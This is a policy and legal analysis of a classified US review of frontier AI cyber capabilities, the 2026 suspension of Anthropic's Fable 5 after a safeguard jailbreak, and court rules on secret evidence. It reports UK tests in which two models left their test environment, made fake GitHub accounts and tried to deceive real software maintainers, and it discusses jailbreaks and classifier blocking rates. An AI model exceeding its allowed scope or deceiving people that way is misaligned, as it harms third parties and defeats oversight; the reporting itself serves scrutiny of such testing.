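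The public knows this much about the six parts of the test:

| Part | Official information | Reported by journalists | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Advanced cyber capabilities | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks | What those terms mean |
| Threshold | The NSA's director has the final say | It is classified | The score |
| Method | The benchmarking process is classified | Nearly finished models, secure storage, access logs, reviewers from several offices | Tools, attempts, time limits, use of safety filters |
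| Items | Nothing | Nothing | The number, type and source of the tasks |
| Scoring rule | Nothing | Nothing | How testers count partial successes and check for errors |
| Results | Developers may receive assessments "as appropriate" | The administration has rejected or pulled back several models | Which models, their scores and the reasons |

The mushroom firm was missing only one of the six parts. Large AI developers probably know much more than this table shows, but the order doesn't entitle them to any of that additional information.

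### Who has read the rules

The White House announced on Monday, August 3, that it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't reveal the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had commented on the draft, and with other companies including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

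Companies that were not invited learned almost nothing about the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participants would receive the details. A source told Nolan that only a few companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The administration responds that it is working with "many more" companies than the three that saw the draft.

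Smaller developers and those that release open models, which anyone can download, worry that the framework will favour the largest companies. Nolan reported that some think excluding open models could help their makers avoid a possible delay of weeks, while others think it could hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exclusion also covers the downloadable Chinese models that Washington worries about most, although their makers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

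In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that their letter argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The argument is most convincing for a company just behind the leaders. Its next model might be covered, and it has to plan the release without knowing the rules that its larger competitors have read. A company several years behind loses much less, since Axios's sources expected many developers of less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

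### Halted reports and blank pages

CAISI's public reports used to give outsiders another source of information. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, for example, let anyone compare a government measurement with the developer's own figures. But soon after Trump signed the order, officials told the center to pause its public reports while they implemented it, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

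The pause lasted longer than the 60 days the departments had to build the benchmark and framework. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August. In November the center was still not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics affect the findings, while others thought it might bring the center more influence and money.

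In August, Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. On September 1 it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House science office to enforce the request, as Allen described. The NSA is not a defendant, and the request was for the unclassified rules, so a complete victory would probably reveal how the review works without exposing any test items.

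The government responded within two weeks by releasing 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement, but on November 2 The Information reported that the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents despite it.

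The head of that office, Sean Cairncross, left later in November. Otto (2026) reported in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* that the Pentagon's chief information officer was expected to fill the post temporarily. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, among others, about covered models. A change like this may matter a good deal to developers when a review depends on unpublished rules, because an understanding they reached with one official may not bind the next.

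### What other government testers share

CAISI has agreements with five developers. The first two, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

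In return, the center gives developers feedback on their models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It is unclear whether the feedback includes a record of the model's attempts, which a developer could check for broken tasks and unsuitable tools. Unclassified feedback would have a considerable advantage over a classified assessment because the company could show it to the engineers who built the model.

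The public has weaker guarantees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Transformer notes that no law sets out CAISI's current duties. Its reports were therefore probably a matter of policy, which made them easy to stop.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, still publishes at least some results. Nolan describes cybersecurity tests from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. The models created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintained real software. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and said they came from a few connected behaviours.

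The institute also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters. The developers could use this information to try to reproduce the behaviour, and outsiders could see that ordinary users would not have had these unfiltered models. The institute admitted that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had left the intended test environment. Nolan did not report whether Anthropic and OpenAI could read the tasks or the full logs, so the case is better evidence of what the institute tells the public than of what it shows developers.

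A British test could give a developer a second opinion on a classified American one. If the results differed widely, the developer would have a reason to ask about both evaluators' tools and tasks. But this may depend on the unpublished framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether American developers could share covered models with foreign governments. A second opinion would also be much less useful if the British institute could start only after the American result.

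### The case for classifying the benchmark

Officials have said little in public about why the benchmark is secret, but the argument for secrecy is strong. A realistic hacking test needs attacks that work against well-defended systems, and the NSA knows many of these from its own spying. VandeHei notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. If the testers use that knowledge, publishing the tasks could reveal how the United States breaks into foreign networks, or which American systems are still vulnerable. Publishing even the threshold might help an enemy estimate how strong an attack the government thinks it can withstand.

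The NSA also has far more people for the work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models properly. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News. Moving the benchmark to an open civilian agency might increase trust in it, but without much more money and access to secret techniques, that agency would probably produce an easier, less realistic test.

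Sharing the test items also raises the risk of theft, because spies could steal them from any company that receives them. On December 8 the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target too.

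Recent work on encryption shows how a temporary secret can protect people. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reported that the secret held for months. In early December the NSA published a warning and instructions for moving to stronger encryption, and OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. If the companies had announced this in the summer, attackers might have started looking for the same weaknesses before organisations knew how to respond.

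However, that secret was about a discovery, and officials revealed the danger once they had advice to give. The order has no similar provision for releasing old test items or results after the risk has passed.

Many critics accept part of the argument for secrecy. De Mooy agrees that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that qualify a model as covered, the standard of evidence and the procedure for deciding. Publishing these would not give an attacker a working technique. The framework is also unclassified, so officials cannot defend withholding it on the same grounds as the test items.

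Other critics object to who controls the process. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under a civilian-led framework, told Nolan that the work belongs in an agency where people can see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise called for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

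These objections don't show that the benchmark is inaccurate, which critics could hardly prove without seeing it. But Ibrahim's complaint is difficult to answer. The NSA's expertise makes it likely that the tasks are realistic, but it is weaker evidence that the scoring works or that the threshold is sensible. Epoch AI's mathematicians were experts too, and FrontierMath still contained many faulty problems.

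### Voluntary in practice

The first clear example of the government influencing a release under the new policy came before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

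The think tank argues that OpenAI had little choice, because the government had just used export controls against Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was sensible for a model with strong hacking skills. Either way, the company no longer fully controlled the delay. De Mooy uses the case to show that an "up to 30 days" limit leaves questions open, including when the period starts, when officials may extend it and whether the developer may go ahead when it ends.

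VandeHei's December 6 report suggests that the government's influence has grown since then, because the rejections it describes are hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary review. Two days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The Straits Times took this as a response to reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that companies had paused their work under pressure. The statement is therefore only weak evidence against VandeHei's separate claim about rejected models.

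VandeHei did not name the models or the officials who rejected them. The developers may have fixed and resubmitted some of the models, and others may have been early versions that they never intended to sell. It is also unclear whether officials gave the developers a score and a list of dangerous abilities to remove, or simply asked them to wait.

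## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a developer disputes evidence it was not given

Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June 2026 left a much fuller public record than the rejections VandeHei described. The department forced the company to withdraw two models after Amazon reported a weakness in the safeguards of one of them. Officials acted on that weakness rather than on a score from the classified benchmark, which was still unfinished. Anthropic's position was still similar to that of a developer with an unexplained score, because it had to answer technical evidence that officials described but did not hand over.

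### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

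Nobody had claimed that the safeguards were perfect. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the launch version and got past its safeguards for some requests within a few hours, but could not get the model to complete long attacks. The institute warned that its short test did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others. Another jailbreak was therefore likely, and its importance would depend on how much harm it could do.

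Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one within days and told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The next day officials telephoned Anthropic. They called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to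 check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

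### Two accounts of one afternoon

Both sides gave reporters their accounts, mostly anonymously. The table draws on Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

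| Disputed point | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the executive order | The government did not object to the release in several conversations |
| Warning | Officials spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation |
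| Evidence | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | The government gave only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics |
| Danger | The jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Other public models could do the same things without a jailbreak |
| Response | The company dismissed the fault as isolated and showed a "lack of seriousness" | The company never refused to fix anything |

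The two accounts of the warning are partly compatible. More than four hours passed between the call and the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials three times that day. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Officials could in good faith have seen this as a refusal, while Amodei saw it as a reasonable request to see the evidence first.

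Anthropic's complaint about the letter has independent support. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain which uses the department feared.

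### Arguing with a report that might be the right one

On June 12, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. This put it in a better position than the mushroom firm, which never saw a photograph. But officials had not confirmed that they had relied on this report, or given Anthropic any analysis the NSA had done of it.

The company tried to show that the report's findings were unremarkable. It gave the same problems to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results. All eight of the other models it tested achieved the most advanced result in the report. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter, which said Anthropic's models were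 good at such work but "not uniquely good".

This reply is strong if officials were worried only about the results in the report. It is weaker if they thought the same jailbreak would also work for more dangerous requests, because a jailbreak that produces only minor results still shows that the safeguards can fail. A tester could settle the matter by choosing tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, then trying them on Fable 5 with the jailbreak. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic says the technique did not give access to any abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published the experiments behind that statement.

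Outsiders also have to take some of Anthropic's evidence on trust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that others cannot reproduce several of the company's strongest benchmark results, often because the results depend on internal tools. It noted that this is common among AI developers.

#### A possible second reason

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The White House claimed it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese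 access in their conversations about the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

If this was part of the reason, Anthropic could have disproved every claim about the jailbreak and still lost the argument. A written explanation would have shown the company which concern it had to answer.

### What the government has not published

On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for many of the missing details. They asked about the technical evaluations behind the order and who had carried them out (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to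 lift the restrictions. The members offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that no review by other departments was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessments were CAISI's job.

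That answer does not make clear whether CAISI had tested the safeguards before the order or only afterwards. A White House official had told Politico about the NSA's role in checking the findings, but not about any role for CAISI. The government has apparently not published any test results from either agency, or the standard that Fable 5 failed to meet.

### A new safeguard and a partial return

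Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14. According to early press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and future releases, but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

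For Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The company did not say how many attempts it had made. A tester would need about 300 independent attempts, all of them blocked, to be 95% confident that the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts. Even if only 1% of attempts succeeded, each independently, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although so many attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to notice.

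A classifier can achieve a high blocking rate by blocking nearly everything, so a fair test also has to count false alarms. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but gave no figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier does not remove any ability from the model or protect against undiscovered jailbreaks.

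CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing reports by then, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of their conclusions. If that summary is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. This would not prove the order wrong, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

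### What settled the dispute

The new classifier gave the two sides something they could agree on. Anyone with Amazon's report could run the technique against the old and new safeguards and count how often each blocked it. The test was repeatable and covered one named fault, and nobody had to admit a mistake to accept the result.

No one ruled on the original finding. Lutnick said the withdrawal was based on "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion usually means a product reaching someone who should not have it. His wording describes the risks as of June 30, so it is consistent with either a real danger that Anthropic had fixed or a danger that officials had overestimated. Anthropic still maintained that the fault was minor.

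The new classifier also can't explain the whole settlement, because it was for Fable 5 and Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 as well. At the same time, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. These promises may have mattered as much as the test, since Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

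The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In June the two sides disagreed mainly about the first two. With such a scale, they would at least have known what to measure, although the companies helping to write it have an interest in setting a high bar for a recall.

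### Why a benchmark score would be harder to dispute

Anthropic could respond within weeks because it had learned from Amazon, not the government, exactly which technique to block. It could also run other companies' models on the same problems to argue that Fable 5 was not unusual. A developer told only that its model solved 108 of 200 hidden tasks has no single fault to repair, and it cannot make the same comparison because only the agency can run other models on those tasks.

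The June dispute also concerned safeguards, whereas the benchmark is supposed to measure hacking ability. The case therefore does not show whether the hidden tasks are sound or the threshold is sensible. It is better evidence of how officials may treat a developer that questions a result, since they described their evidence by telephone and acted the same day.

### OpenAI's limited release and the argument about licensing

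While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The model went first to around 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, Quartz reported.

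OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that, in its own testing, the strongest version did not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. The model found flaws in web browsers but did not build a complete working attack without help. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. It accepted the limited release as a short-term step, but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

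CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This gave the company a chance to spot unsuitable tools or misunderstandings during testing. OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

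Critics think this describes the law better than the practice. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but thinks it put pressure on every other developer, not just OpenAI.

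Officials' statements support the critics. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to its models, and when Lutnick announced the end of the restrictions, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Companies can still decline to take part, but they now know that the bureau might restrict their models if they do.

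Anthropic, however, had given the government access to Fable 5 before the launch, so its case is not an example of a company punished for staying out of the voluntary scheme. The model was still suspended three days after its release. An authority that revokes an ordinary licence usually has to explain why, which gives the holder some protection. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can go through a review, hear no objection, and still not know whether it may keep its model on the market.

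## Legal rights to see and challenge secret evidence

No court decided whether the Commerce Department should have shown Anthropic its evidence against Fable 5. American judges have faced similar questions in cases about cement dust, an engineer's security clearance, a wind farm and two Saudi pilots. They have generally required officials to explain their actions, show the unclassified evidence and listen to a reply, but have let officials withhold classified evidence. To sue, a firm also needs a decision that a court can review, which an AI developer may not have.

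### Test data from two cement plants

In 1971 the EPA limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds for every ton of raw material. It based the limit partly on tests at a plant in Pennsylvania and another in Oregon, but manufacturers did not get the test details until April 1972, four months after the limit became final. One company gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed dust controls for cement plants. Striker calculated that the correct result for one of the Pennsylvania tests was about 0.404 pounds per ton, not the reported 0.202, and therefore above the limit.

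The manufacturers sued in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies. The court sent Striker's analysis to the EPA, which filed it without answering it. Leventhal (1973), writing for the court in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, sent the matter back to the EPA again and held that an agency should not base rules on important data "known only to the agency". An agency has to answer a criticism only if the critic shows how the mistake could have affected the result, as Striker had done. The court upheld the cement standards two years later, after the EPA had responded, according to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

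Courts still enforce this principle. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the D.C. Circuit struck down a ban on cords for custom-made window coverings. One reason was that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had relied on a database of children's injuries without disclosing "critical factual material".

An AI developer could argue that the threshold for covered models is also a general rule, so the government should disclose the data behind it. But the law on rule-making exempts military functions, and officials would probably claim that exemption for a benchmark run by the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected no public comment process for the classified criteria. The cement case is also less useful to a firm disputing a single product's score, because it concerned a standard for a whole industry.

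### An engineer, a wind farm and two pilots

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, managed a company that made secret equipment for the armed forces. When the government withdrew his security clearance in the 1950s, he went from earning $18,000 a year to working as a draftsman for $4,400. Officials withheld much of the evidence at his hearings. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), but only because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised officials to take away someone's profession while withholding evidence from them. President Eisenhower issued an order with new procedures the next year. In 1988 the court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should not normally second-guess a refusal.

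The *Greene* ruling would not help a developer challenge the classified benchmark itself, because President Trump's order explicitly calls for it. The ruling would be more useful against officials who used a benchmark score to block a release, since the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, won a broader right. In 2012 it bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, near a Navy site. A government committee that reviews foreign investments found a security threat, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated the Constitution by depriving Ralls of its property without due process of law. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the president's decision and an opportunity to respond.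 It could still withhold classified evidence.

Ralls had not asked for approval before buying the wind farms. The court held that Ralls still had the right to a fair procedure, because companies could choose whether and when to notify the committee. A developer that declines the voluntary AI review could make the same argument if officials later restrict its model.

The pilots, Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, received much less. They held American licences but flew abroad, and had not flown Saudi Arabian Airlines flights to the United States for nine and four years, respectively. The TSA told them that they posed a security threat but withheld the factual basis for that finding because it was classified. They replied that they could not rebut accusations they had not seen, and lost their licences.

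The judges read the intelligence reports in private. Rogers (2004), in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*, wrote that the reasons for the TSA's conclusion were "obvious" from a short record. The court weighed the pilots' interest in flying, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in preventing another attack with aircraft. It found that a written reply, a fresh review by a senior official and the judges' private reading were enough protection. The D.C. Circuit (2023) applied the same test and again ruled for the TSA. In the U.S. Code's *Certificate actions in response to a security threat*, Congress has added a hearing for some pilots, at which an administrative judge reads the classified evidence alone.

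Private reading by judges is a weaker safeguard for a technical test than for an intelligence report. A judge may be able to tell whether an intelligence report supports an accusation, but would probably not notice that a scoring program had rejected correct answers. In the cement case, the reported figure of 0.202 looked good until an engineer from outside the agency examined how the testers had taken their samples. Developers could use the high error rates in AI benchmarks to argue that the risk of a mistake is greater than it was in the pilots' case.

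### What an AI developer could challenge

Federal law lets courts review an agency's final action. The Supreme Court has explained that an action is final only if the agency has completed its decision-making and the decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A binding order to withdraw a model clearly qualifies, but a finding by the NSA's director that a model is covered may not, because the developer can legally decline to take part in what follows.

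That could change if the finding had consequences under another law or a contract. In 2016 the Supreme Court let landowners challenge an official finding that their land contained protected waters, even though the finding didn't order them to do anything. The finding still had legal consequences, because the opposite finding would have temporarily protected them from government lawsuits.

The executive order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, according to its final section, published by the Federal Register. This clause is standard in such orders, and it means a developer probably can't sue just because officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or refused to share an assessment. The clause does not remove rights under the Constitution or laws passed by Congress.

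| Official action | Possible legal challenge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's director finds that a model is covered | Due process, or review of a final agency action | The finding may have no legal consequences |
| Officials ask a developer to delay a release | A claim that officials coerced the company | The company agreed, and there may be no written decision |
| The Commerce Department requires an export licence | Due process, free speech, or lack of legal authority | Congress has excluded the usual review |
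| The Pentagon bars a product from its supply chain | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Judges defer to the department on national security |

Unlike the banks in the stress-test lawsuit, a developer that delays a model at officials' request would first have to show that the request was really an order. Evidence that officials had threatened to use export controls would help.

### Limits on review of export controls

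The most likely legal basis for the June directive against Anthropic was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. Congress exempted decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. An exporter therefore cannot use the usual argument that officials misread the evidence or ignored an important fact.

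The exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department to the under secretary in charge of export controls. In 2026 that was Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the directive before Congress and so would have been reviewing a decision he had publicly supported.

A court can consider whether officials went beyond the powers that Congress gave them, but this argument rarely works. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made it after the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Changji Esquel in 2022 because it had not shown the extreme and obvious legal error that such a claim requires. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", which is a long, desperate throw in American football.

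Constitutional claims have a better chance. The law in the Ralls case also barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that it did not clearly bar complaints about unfair procedure. A developer could use the same reasoning to demand the unclassified evidence behind an export order. It could also argue that the order restricts speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export limits on encryption software this way and won before a three-judge appeals panel. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before there was a final decision.

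Even a developer with a strong case may not get a ruling in time. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, far less time than an ordinary lawsuit takes. A court can sometimes still hear a challenge after an order is withdrawn. One of the temporary orders against Ralls lasted only 57 days, and the court agreed to consider the challenge because similar orders would keep expiring before judges could rule. A later ruling might protect a developer from future orders, but it would not restore the lost sales.

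### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did go to court over a different dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

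In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supports Anthropic's position. Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process because the government had not shown any urgency that justified acting before hearing from the company.

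The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law used for that designation normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes a supplier, but the agency's head can delay both for an urgent national security reason. The Pentagon's written determination was dated March 3 and reached Anthropic on March 19, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). By then the company had already asked the court for an emergency suspension. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) still found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company a fair chance to contest them.

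The majority said that questions involving national security called for "more deference" to the department. Under the law, a supply-chain risk includes the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this meant sabotage by hostile actors, but the majority decided that the law did not require bad intent. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to deal with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She objected that a supplier could now become a security risk by openly enforcing its contract.

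The rulings concern different laws and separate Pentagon decisions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they show that much may depend on whether judges believe the government's stated reason. Lin examined the officials' motives and found retaliation, while the appeals court accepted that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

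Neither case depended on a hidden test. Anthropic knew how it had restricted Claude and what the contract said, so it could argue about nearly everything that mattered. The appeals ruling is therefore limited evidence of how judges would treat a secret benchmark score, but stronger evidence that they might accept reasons given after a decision and that emergency relief would be hard to get. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They described what Anthropic faced as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

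### European law on unpublished rules

In September 2005, Gottfried Heinrich boarded an aircraft in Vienna with tennis rackets in his cabin bag, and security staff ordered him off. The list of prohibited items was in an annex to an EU regulation, and the European Commission had never published the annex. In 2009 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the annex could not bind passengers. People must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and the list did not need to be secret.

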